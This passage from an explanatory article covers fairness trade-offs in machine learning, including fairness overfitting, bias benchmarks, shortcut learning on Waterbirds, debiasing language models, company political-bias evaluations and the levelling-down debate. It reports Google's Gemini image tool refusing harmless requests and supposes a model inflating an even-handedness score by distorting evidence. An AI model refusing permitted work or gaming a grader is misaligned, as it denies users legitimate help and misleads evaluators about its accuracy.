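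For a network that memorises its data, the quantity I can be so large that this limit exceeds 100 points and is useless. The researchers therefore proved tighter versions based on a thought experiment in which people come in pairs and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training data. The more that can be inferred about the coin tosses from the network's fairness gaps, the more it may have overfitted. In experiments on the COMPAS and Adult data, with 1,050 training runs behind each point, these limits rose and fell with the actual overfitting. Ordinary training and all three fairness penalties in the first COMPAS test overfitted, especially with little data, and in some cases a penalty led to twice as much overfitting as ordinary training.

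Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS examples, this cut one method's gap between the sexes on test data from 2.6 points to 0.3, but another's only from 13.6 to 12.6. Balanced batches add no new people to the smaller group, so they may help mainly by giving a steadier estimate of the gap at each training step. The comparison measured only the gap, so it doesn't show how balancing affects accuracy.

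### Benchmark comparisons

Most of these remedies were tested by the people who proposed them, usually on one or two data sets. Benchmarks compare many methods under the same conditions, and their results are less encouraging. *MEDFAIR* (2022) compared methods across a large collection of medical images and found none that was significantly better than ordinary training on any measure, and the same was true on data from new sources. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments and found that engineers could generally control the balance between fairness and performance by changing the weight on fairness, except in adversarial training. Penalizing statistical dependence between the output and the group gave the best balance.

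The most thorough comparison for images is Tan, Hu and Zhang's *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). They tuned each method separately on seven data sets, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. Many fairness methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training, and the choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected both fairness and accuracy. Some earlier successes may therefore have come from comparing a tuned fairness method with a poorly tuned ordinary network.

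Penalties can improve some fairness measures in deep networks. In a task of recognising wavy hair, a penalty on the gap raised the equalised-odds score on test data from 81.9 to 93.9 (higher is fairer) and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%. But on five of the seven data sets, the version of this method that the researchers selected performed worse for both groups than ordinary training did.

Tan and colleagues recommend data augmentation instead, training on randomly altered copies of the images. It raised overall performance on all seven data sets, and performance for the worst-served group on six. They describe this as improving both fairness and accuracy, but in their results the performance gap between groups narrowed on only two data sets and widened on the other five. Augmentation is a good way to help all groups, but an engineer who needs equal results will usually need another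 method as well.

### Foundation models

Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to their particular task. Tan and colleagues tested several models that handle both images and text, without any fairness training. Larger models were usually more accurate but not consistently fairer. In the LLaVA family, the average accuracy gap between groups grew from 3.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.3 at 34 billion, while in the Gemma 3 family it fell from 10.5 at 4 billion to 3.2 at 27 billion. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

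The medical imaging benchmark *FairMedFM* (2024) covers 20 foundation models and 17 data sets. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) froze a single model and trained three kinds of add-on to detect eight conditions. The largest add-on, with 38 million parameters, was the most accurate for every condition. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the simplest. Performance gaps by race, sex and X-ray angle narrowed for some conditions and widened for others.

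The study also casts doubt on a common assumption behind adversarial training, that a network is fairer when it carries less information about a person's group. When the add-on used only the model's early layers, its features contained the least information about race, but some of the gaps were among the largest. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure fairness directly for each task. They tested one model on one data set and did not train for fairness, so the study does not show how well a fairness penalty would work on such a model.

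### Cost in principle, cost of the method and noise

When a fair network turns out less accurate than an ordinary one, there are several possible causes. The cost in principle is the accuracy that even the best possible model would lose, such as the 15 points that demographic parity takes from a perfect predictor in the loan example. The cost of the method is the extra accuracy lost because training failed to find that best model. Noise is the variation that would appear if the engineer trained the same network again or tested it on different people. In symbols, the measured loss of accuracy is

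C + (s_fair − s_ordinary) + noise

where C is the cost in principle and s is how far each network falls short of the most accurate model possible at its own level of fairness.

The measured loss in accuracy can be negative, even though C cannot. In the hair-colour experiment, flooding and adjusted thresholds gave a network that was both fairer and 0.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Unless that was noise, the ordinary network must have fallen further short of its best possible accuracy than the fairer network did of its own. MinDiff, however, made the large network less accurate without narrowing its gap, so that loss came from the method and not from any gain in fairness.

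Fairness gaps vary more between training runs than accuracy does. Han and colleagues trained ordinary networks ten times with different random starts and different splits of the data. On the COMPAS data, accuracy was 67.1% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while the equalised-odds gap between the sexes was 19.7 points with a standard deviation of 6.0. On a set of 1,000 German loan records, the gap was 14.5 points with a standard deviation of 11.6. In a single run on data like these, an ineffective method could easily appear to reduce the gap.

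Repeating the training does not remove all the noise if the test set stays the same. The standard test set of celebrity photographs contains only 180 blond men. If a network correctly classifies about half of them, its true positive rate for blond men has a standard error of 3.7 points, however many times the researchers retrain it. To reduce that to half a point, the test set would need to contain 10,000 blond men.

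An experiment could separate the three quantities if the researchers knew the true probability behind every label. They could keep real photographs but draw the labels from a formula of their own, based on visible features and group. They would then proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the most accurate rule with and without the fairness limit, using the known probabilities. The difference in accuracy is the cost in principle.
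2. Train ordinary and fair networks with equal effort on tuning, and include networks with the same regularisation or balanced data but no penalty.
3. Train further networks with the penalty but with people's groups shuffled at random. Any accuracy lost here comes from the way the penalty disturbs training, since the shuffled groups have no real differences to remove.
4. Repeat everything with at least 20 random starts and fresh samples of training data, and test on thousands of people from even the smallest group.

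The average accuracy loss beyond what fairness requires in principle would be due to the method, and the spread between repetitions would measure the noise. Running the experiment with networks of several sizes would also show whether fairness overfitting grows with size.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real data, so researchers can only estimate the best possible accuracy at a given level of fairness from the most accurate model found so far, and a better one may exist. If ten methods all lose two points of accuracy, the loss may be unavoidable, or it may come from a weakness that all ten share.

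## Whether removing bias makes a model less accurate

Removing bias from a network changes how much its output depends on things such as the background of a photograph, a stereotype about women or a political leaning. A network that stops using a piece of information will usually score lower on any test where that information helps, but it may still do its intended job just as well or better.

### Waterbirds

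To study shortcuts, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a data set of photographed birds placed on new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label even though it doesn't determine the kind of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land.

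The researchers treated each combination of bird and background as a group and compared ordinary training with training on the worst-group loss. Average accuracy in this table is for new photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group, default settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
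| Ordinary, strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group, early stopping | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With default settings, both networks memorised the training photographs, so the worst-group loss had little left to correct. It still helped on Waterbirds, but both networks scored 41.1% on their worst group when classifying celebrities' hair colour. Early stopping and a penalty 10,000 times stronger than the default both prevent memorisation, but ordinary training then does poorly on the rare photographs. Under the strong penalty, it classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even in training, compared with 97.5% for worst-group training.

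Compared with the ordinary network at default settings, worst-group training with the strong penalty lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points. Such gains barely raise the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the photographs.

Results on other data were similar. In classifying hair colour, the strong penalty and worst-group training together raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, a task where models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut. Combining early stopping with worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy from 65.7% to 77.7% and lowered the average from 82.5% to 81.4%.

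### Why the same shortcut helps on one test and hurts on another

Suppose 95% of waterbirds in the training data are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. A blurred photograph shows a bird on water. Judged by its shape alone, the bird is three times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird. Water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds, so the combined odds are 19 to 3 in favour of a waterbird. Among such photographs collected in the same way as the training data, "waterbird" is right 86% of the time. A network that ignored the background would predict "landbird" and be right 14% of the time.

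Now suppose someone uses the network in a place where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The background no longer helps distinguish the birds, so "waterbird" is right in only 25% of the same cases and "landbird" in 75%.

More generally, let q be the share of photographs in which the background matches the bird. If a network that uses the background has accuracy a on those photographs and b on the rest, its overall accuracy is

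qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a network that uses the background has accuracy a = 99% when the background matches and b = 70% when it doesn't, while a network that ignores the background has accuracy s = 94% in both cases. The network that ignores the background is more accurate when q, the share of photographs with a matching background, is below (s − b)/(a − b), or about 83%. Using the background gives an accuracy of 97.6% if it matches in 95% of photographs, but only 84.5% if it matches in half of them.

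Which network looks more accurate therefore depends on the test set. The official Waterbirds test set has 5,794 photographs, and *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that its groups are imbalanced to a different degree from those in the training set. The unweighted share of correct answers on it would differ from the average in the table.

Here removing the bias conflicts only with accuracy on a test set, since changing the background doesn't change the bird. But an ecologist might use the network only at one lake, where the link between bird and background is stable. The background is then evidence about the bird, and a network that ignored it would be less accurate in practice.

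Few developers can be that sure where people will use their model. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia did worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, a network could use the hospital to help predict pneumonia.

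### Simpler remedies for shortcuts

Worst-group training requires a group label for every training example. In 2021, Evan Liu and colleagues proposed Just Train Twice, a method that needs group labels only for a small validation set, which is used to choose its settings. Engineers train a network briefly, find the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network that gives those examples more weight. Those examples are often the ones where the shortcut fails. Across four data sets, the method closed about three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary and worst-group training.

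Another option is to balance the data. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found around the same time that discarding examples until all groups are the same size, or weighting the groups equally, worked about as well as more complicated methods. Discarding shrinks Waterbirds from 4,795 photographs to 224, with 56 in each of its four groups. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed that retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set can match or beat the specialised methods. The later hair-colour results of Mao and colleagues are consistent with this.

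These remedies remain useful against shortcuts that engineers already know about. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 data sets in 2023. The methods helped when the problem was a shortcut or a rare label, but did little when some kinds of people or objects were rare in the training data or missing from it. An engineer who has not noticed a shortcut cannot balance the data against it, although Just Train Twice may find some of the affected examples.

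### Reducing stereotypes in text and images

Developers can weaken a stereotype in several ways. One is to balance the data, for example by adding "The doctor finished her shift" for every "The doctor finished his shift", or by giving pictures of female doctors more weight.

They can also use preference training, in which people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt. A common version gives each answer a score r and minimises

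−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If an answer that assumes a nurse is a woman scores 1.0 and a neutral answer scores 0.5, but the raters prefer the neutral one, the loss is 0.97. Swapping the two scores lowers the loss to 0.47. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest method is to give the model an instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes, which requires no training.

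Removing bias in any of these ways can worsen a language model's predictions of ordinary text. Suppose that in the training examples, "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325 on that word. A model that gives each pronoun 0.5 predicts the text less well, with a loss of 0.693. When the nurse is a man and the next word is "he", however, the balanced model has the lower loss, 0.693 compared with 2.303.

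The sentence does not reveal the nurse's sex, so the higher average loss means that the model predicts the text less well, not that it is wrong about this nurse. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and a translation program can offer both. But a model that answered "50%" when asked what share of nurses are women would be factually wrong.

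### Google's image generator

Google's Gemini app gave a public example of this difference in February 2024, when Google had just added a feature that could draw people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over the app's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over its apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

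The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players may not want them all of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

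Showing varied people in response to a request for "a football player" does not make the picture less accurate, because the request has no single correct answer. But a picture of a German soldier in 1943 can be historically wrong. Google's tuning treated these requests alike, which made the pictures less accurate in the historical cases. Raghavan gave no figures, so we know that such errors happened but not how often.

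### Questions where groups really differ

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this kind of error in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models reward treating groups identically. Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half.

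Four of the benchmarks are factual. One of these covers American discrimination law, with questions such as which item a shop that bans headwear might have to allow, a baseball cap or a hijab. The other four benchmarks depend on values. For example, the model has to say which of two assumptions about people would do more harm, or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

The researchers used two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which a model correctly identifies a difference, and W the number on which it claims a difference where there is none. Then

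difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

If a model finds 700 of the 1,000 differences and wrongly claims 200 others, its scores are 0.70 and 0.78. A model that always answers "no difference" gets half the questions right and has a difference awareness of zero, but it would get a perfect score on many older benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on popular fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

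The researchers then added four published debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. After being told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The exception was a benchmark on asylum, where the researchers suspect the instructions led models to choose one group instead of denying asylum to both. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to claim more differences that did not exist.

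This is good evidence that a blanket instruction to ignore groups can make a model wrong about facts. It is only indirect evidence about training, because the experiment changed the prompts and not the parameters. Wang and colleagues think a model's alignment training probably affects its difference awareness, but they did not test this. The instructions also lowered scores far more on the benchmarks about values, where the answer key contains the researchers' own moral judgements. Someone who thinks all stereotyped assumptions are equally harmful could accept a lower score there without being mistaken about any fact.

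The loss may also be avoidable. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models have often learned the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out what those differences imply. Its method has the model first identify any relevant difference and then decide. On four benchmarks and ten models, this did significantly better than asking for the answer in one step, even when the one-step version had help that simulated leaked test material. If this account is right, developers may be able to keep equal treatment as the default without making models ignore relevant differences, though the computation would take longer.

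### How companies score political slant

Political slant is harder to score because no data set records the neutral answer to a question about abortion or taxes. OpenAI and Anthropic instead score how a model answers, using another model as the grader.

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 prompts. Each of its 100 topics comes in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader looks for five faults:

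- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. Among OpenAI's older models, o3 scored 0.138 at worst and GPT-4o scored 0.107. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

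Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero for bias. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that the company never defines bias and scores the model's behaviour instead. The score is therefore more useful for checking an answer's tone and emphasis than its truth.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests a model with pairs of requests from opposing sides of the same topic, such as one to defend Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend Republican healthcare policy. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

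The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers. When GPT-5 graded pairs as a check, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them. Anthropic found 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

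Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained directly for this goal, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that match a list of character traits. One trait is that nobody should be able to identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also reinforces the training with instructions it gives the model before each conversation.

Later Claude models have kept or improved these scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a score of 99% for its three 5.5 models in October. The machine-run site also tested two of the models on 36 pairs of its own, and a grader from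 another company passed between 34 and 36 of them. A test this small cannot confirm 99%, because even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a failure rate of about 8%.

### Different tests of the same models

A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one of them when nobody specifies a side. Schaul (2026) tested what models do when no side is specified in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, for the Washington Post, by asking each model more than two dozen political questions and limiting answers to 30 words. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but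 it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said that people do not normally use Claude this way. The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second view, but Gemini's answers usually included one, so the limit alone cannot explain the difference between the models.

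The country matters too. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology gave six models writing tasks on 107 Swedish political issues and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party, while Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender.

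Most tests also leave out what a chatbot remembers about its user. Before the 2026 midterm elections, a Princeton project had 160 Americans ask the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results in which memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This small shift came from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Such requests are rare, making up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

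### When neutrality conflicts with the facts

In many disputes over slant, removing the slant would not make the model less accurate. Schaul found that the OpenAI and DeepSeek models argued against the death penalty. A model that gave both sides instead would be no less accurate, because whether the state should execute murderers depends on values as well as facts.

The objection to neutrality is strongest where the evidence favours one side. Suppose nine out of ten good studies find that a policy reduced crime. If users ask for the case that it worked and the case that it failed, an honest model will have better evidence for the first. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong, so the model could raise its score by overstating the tenth study or leaving out some of the nine, which would make its answers less accurate.

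Some scholars go further and argue that neutrality is impossible. Schaul reports that they see the middle ground as a position of its own, which tends to benefit the stronger side. Gemini even gave arguments for and against the United States conquering territory for its resources. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one value among several, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

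Defenders of even-handedness reply that it applies to values, not established facts. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, separates questions like the speed of light from political questions, where you "have to add your values on top" of the facts. The companies' rules make similar exceptions. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI does not count factual disagreement as dismissing a user's view. Under these rules, a model could make the best case for either side of the crime debate as long as it also said that most of the studies support one side.

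This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled, and political opponents often disagree about that. Governments may also want to influence the decision. For example, Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes the US order on "woke AI" as defining bias partly by reference to the government's own positions.

Users' trust also cannot show whether removing bias makes a model less accurate, because readers may trust a balanced answer without knowing whether its facts are right. Harrison (2025) describes research by Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers, and prompting the models to be more neutral increased users' trust. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party.

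Neither OpenAI's five faults nor Anthropic's measure of even-handedness counts factual errors, so a model's score could improve while its accuracy fell. Developers could check for this by writing pairs of prompts on topics where specialists agree on the main facts, and grading errors and omissions separately from balance. If a new version of the model were more even-handed but made more errors, its training would have sacrificed accuracy for balance. If it made as many errors as before, the training would have changed only its emphasis and tone.

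## Whether equality is worth a loss to the better-served group

People can agree on how much accuracy a fairer model would lose and still disagree about whether to use it. The disagreement is hardest to settle when the loss falls on the better-served group.

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B have cancer. A hospital's scanning program finds 90 of the cancers in A and 70 of those in B. Its engineers could change the program in three ways:

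| | Found in A | Found in B | Total found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current program | 90 | 70 | 160 | 20 points |
| Lower A's rate | 70 | 70 | 140 | 0 |
| Lower both rates | 65 | 65 | 130 | 0 |
| Raise B's rate at A's expense | 83 | 75 | 158 | 8 points |

Lowering A's rate means missing 20 more cancers without finding any more in B. Lowering both rates means missing 30 more, five of them in B. Both changes are levelling down, because they produce equality by making one or both groups worse off and neither better off. If the engineers raise B's rate instead, five more people in B get a diagnosis but seven fewer in A do, perhaps because the hospital has too few radiologists to check every uncertain scan.

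### Equal rates, priority and the greatest total

Someone who cares only about equal rates would accept either of the programs with no gap, even though one misses ten more cancers than the other. Few people defend such a strict rule. However, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, who think nobody can adequately justify an unequal distribution of prediction errors.

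A second rule gives priority to the worst-off. Its strictest form, maximin, is associated with the philosopher John Rawls and counts only the position of the worst-off. Under maximin, the hospital would choose the program that finds 75 cancers in B. Training on the worst-group loss follows the same idea. A milder form gives more weight to benefits for the worse-off but still counts benefits for others. If finding a cancer in B counts 1.5 times as much as finding one in A, the five extra diagnoses in B are worth 7.5 in A, which outweighs the seven lost there. At 1.3 times, they are worth 6.5, and the hospital should keep its current program.

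Utilitarians want the greatest total benefit, so they would also keep the current program, which finds 160 cancers. The argument for a single threshold rests on similar reasoning. The utilitarian judgment depends heavily on group sizes. If A had 900 cancer patients instead of 100, raising B's rate would mean 63 missed cancers in A for five extra diagnoses in B.

These rules are hard to apply to error rates, because moral philosophers usually compare individuals and an error rate describes a group. A patient in A with a missed cancer is no better off than a patient in B with a missed cancer, so defenders of priority need another reason to favour B. They could say that everyone in B starts with a lower chance of a diagnosis, or that people in B get worse health care in general.

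### Vision networks that got worse for both groups

No hospital would deliberately lower both groups to 65%, but training for fairness can have that effect. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested fairness methods on celebrity photographs. The networks had to recognise 13 features, such as glasses, hats and smiles, and the researchers compared results for men and women. The true positive rate here corresponds to the share of cancers found. For each feature, the table takes the sex with the higher rate and the sex with the lower rate, then averages over all 13:

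| Method | Higher true positive rate | Lower true positive rate | Gap in points | Accuracy for the worse-served sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 73.9% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 52.3% | 12.5 → 3.8 | 90.1% → 87.9% |
| FairMixup | 80.9% → 47.9% | 72.9% → 44.3% | 8.0 → 3.6 | 91.4% → 86.4% |
| Reweighting | 72.3% → 67.4% | 57.1% → 59.7% | 15.2 → 7.7 | 89.5% → 89.1% |
| Separate classifier for each sex | 72.3% → 75.6% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 15.2 → 9.6 | 89.5% → 88.9% |
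| Synthetic images | 73.9% → 74.1% | 61.3% → 59.8% | 12.5 → 14.3 | 90.1% → 90.4% |

No method reached exact parity. The penalty and FairMixup, which applies a penalty to blends of data from the two groups, came closest, but with either one the networks missed far more features in both sexes. All seven earlier methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex, by 0.1 to 5.1 points.

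The results for true positive rates are more mixed. Reweighting raised the lower rate, and separate classifiers raised both. But a network can find more hats by predicting "hat" more often, which also produces more false positives, so accuracy can fall even as the true positive rate rises.

Damaging a network can make it look fairer because a network that guesses at random has the same true positive rate in every group. Noise in training or unsuitable synthetic images can push a network toward random guessing. A fairness penalty may also have no real gap to correct in the training data, because a network can treat groups equally on that data but not on new data, a problem called fairness overfitting.

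Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a network by its accuracy for the worst-served group and giving that group more varied training data. Their method repeatedly checks which group does worst on photographs held back from training, then generates new training images by blending similar photographs from that group. It raised accuracy for the worse-served sex by 0.2 points but widened the gap in true positive rates between the sexes. An engineer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the method.

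The method made more difference with people divided into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the feature. Averaged over 32 features, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap between the sexes in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. More varied data can therefore help the worst-served group, but it doesn't always remove the conflict with accuracy.

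### Strict equality by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues blame losses to the better-served group on the way engineers measure fairness. The gap between groups can be zero at any level of performance, so engineers usually choose the most accurate model among those with a small enough gap, and that choice tends to harm the better-served group.

Suppose a lender approves 20 more people in A than in B, and the groups are the same size. Among the people it refused in B, ten have a 45% chance of repaying and another ten have a 30% chance. Among those it approved in A, ten have a 55% chance. Approving the ten in B with a 45% chance and refusing the ten in A closes the gap and loses two correct decisions on average. Approving all 20 in B also closes the gap but loses five. A lender who wants equal approval rates with the least loss of accuracy will therefore refuse the ten people in A, although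 refusing them helps no one in B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because engineers act as if only equality mattered, without having decided that it should. They ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that one group's rate rose while the other's fell. Engineers often report only the gap between groups, which hides which group lost. The toolkit examples are milder than the results for the vision networks, because the disadvantaged group gained. The objection is that the other group's loss may have been unnecessary.

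They propose a minimum rate for every group instead:

minimise L(θ) subject to r_g(θ) ≥ m for every group g

where r_g is the group's true positive rate, approval rate or another rate that matters for the decision. If the hospital sets m at 75%, its engineers have to improve the scan for B but gain nothing by making it worse for A.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data by adjusting thresholds for men and women. Raising women's rate of positive decisions to the men's level produced parity without changing any decisions about men, but it lowered accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. They also tried raising women's rate only to the level it reached under ordinary parity. This was more accurate than ordinary parity and harmed no men, but it left a gap between men's and women's rates. They show these results on training data and did not train a deep network,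 so the experiment gives little evidence of how well minimum rates would hold for new people.

The hospital still has to choose the minimum. At 60%, the current program already passes and B gets no help. At 90%, the hospital might have to call back many healthy people in B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a different combination, in which engineers reduce inequality but must not let any group fall below its own baseline. This rule prevents levelling down. But if the hospital set the baselines at the current 90% and 70%, it would also have to reject the program that finds five more cancers in B.

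### The levelling-down objection

Moral philosophers debated levelling down long before engineers did. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture first given in 1991, Parfit distinguished two reasons for wanting equality. Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality for another reason, usually that someone caused it unjustly.

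The levelling-down objection is aimed at telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself. Lang explains in *Levelling down revisited* that, on this view, the badness disappears however people restore equality. Telic egalitarians therefore have to say that missing 20 more cancers in A would make things better in one way. Many people find this absurd, since nobody would be better off. Those who give priority to the worst-off avoid the objection because they care about how badly off people are, not about the gap between them.

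Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. Parfit illustrates their view with three outcomes, in which higher numbers mean better lives:

| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Complete equality | 150 | 150 |
| Slight inequality | 199 | 200 |
| Great inequality | 101 | 200 |

Most people who value both equality and total benefit would prefer slight inequality to complete equality if it made everyone much better off. They would still prefer complete equality to great inequality, even though complete equality gives a slightly lower total. The choice becomes harder when the worse-off half is between 120 and 150, and Parfit thinks there is no principled way to weigh equality against total benefit.

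On this view, levelling down is always worse overall. But Parfit (2012) argued that this reply is not enough, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts can make an outcome better. Egalitarians who also value other things still have to explain how missing more cancers could be an improvement in any respect.

Larry Temkin takes up that challenge in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He argues that an outcome can be better in some respect even if it is better for nobody. For instance, if cruel people live better lives than kind ones, we may think this unjust even if changing it would benefit no one.

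O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, thinks inequality is bad because it stigmatises people, lets some dominate others, weakens self-respect and makes people servile, rather than bad in itself. On this view, levelling down does good only if it reduces those harms. Patients in B may well feel like second-class citizens if their hospital tolerates a scan that works worse for them, but it is hard to see how missing more cancers in A would restore their self-respect.

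### Scarce goods and equal standing

Finding cancer in someone from group A usually takes nothing away from group B. Jobs are different, because people compete for them. Suppose 100 qualified people from each group apply to an employer, whose screening program passes 90 from A and 70 from B. The employer then picks 80 of these 160 people at random, so on average it hires 45 from A and 35 from B. If engineers lower A's pass rate to 70%, the employer picks 80 people from 140 and hires, on average, 40 from each group.

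Five more people in B get jobs, even though B's pass rate is still 70% and the change looks like levelling down. The employer still hires 80 qualified people. Equal error rates can therefore help the worse-served group when a decision distributes a scarce good, even if that group's own rate doesn't change. Raising B's pass rate to 90% would have the same result, if the engineers could do it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down may be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage in access to a scarce resource. They add that fairness methods are badly suited to this, because a classifier normally has no information about how much of the resource is available.

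Equality can also matter because of what a decision implies about people's standing. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the city had shown that it would rather have no pools than let them swim together. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples during a dispute over whether same-sex couples could marry. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support, because the officials would not grant other couples a status they had to deny to same-sex couples.

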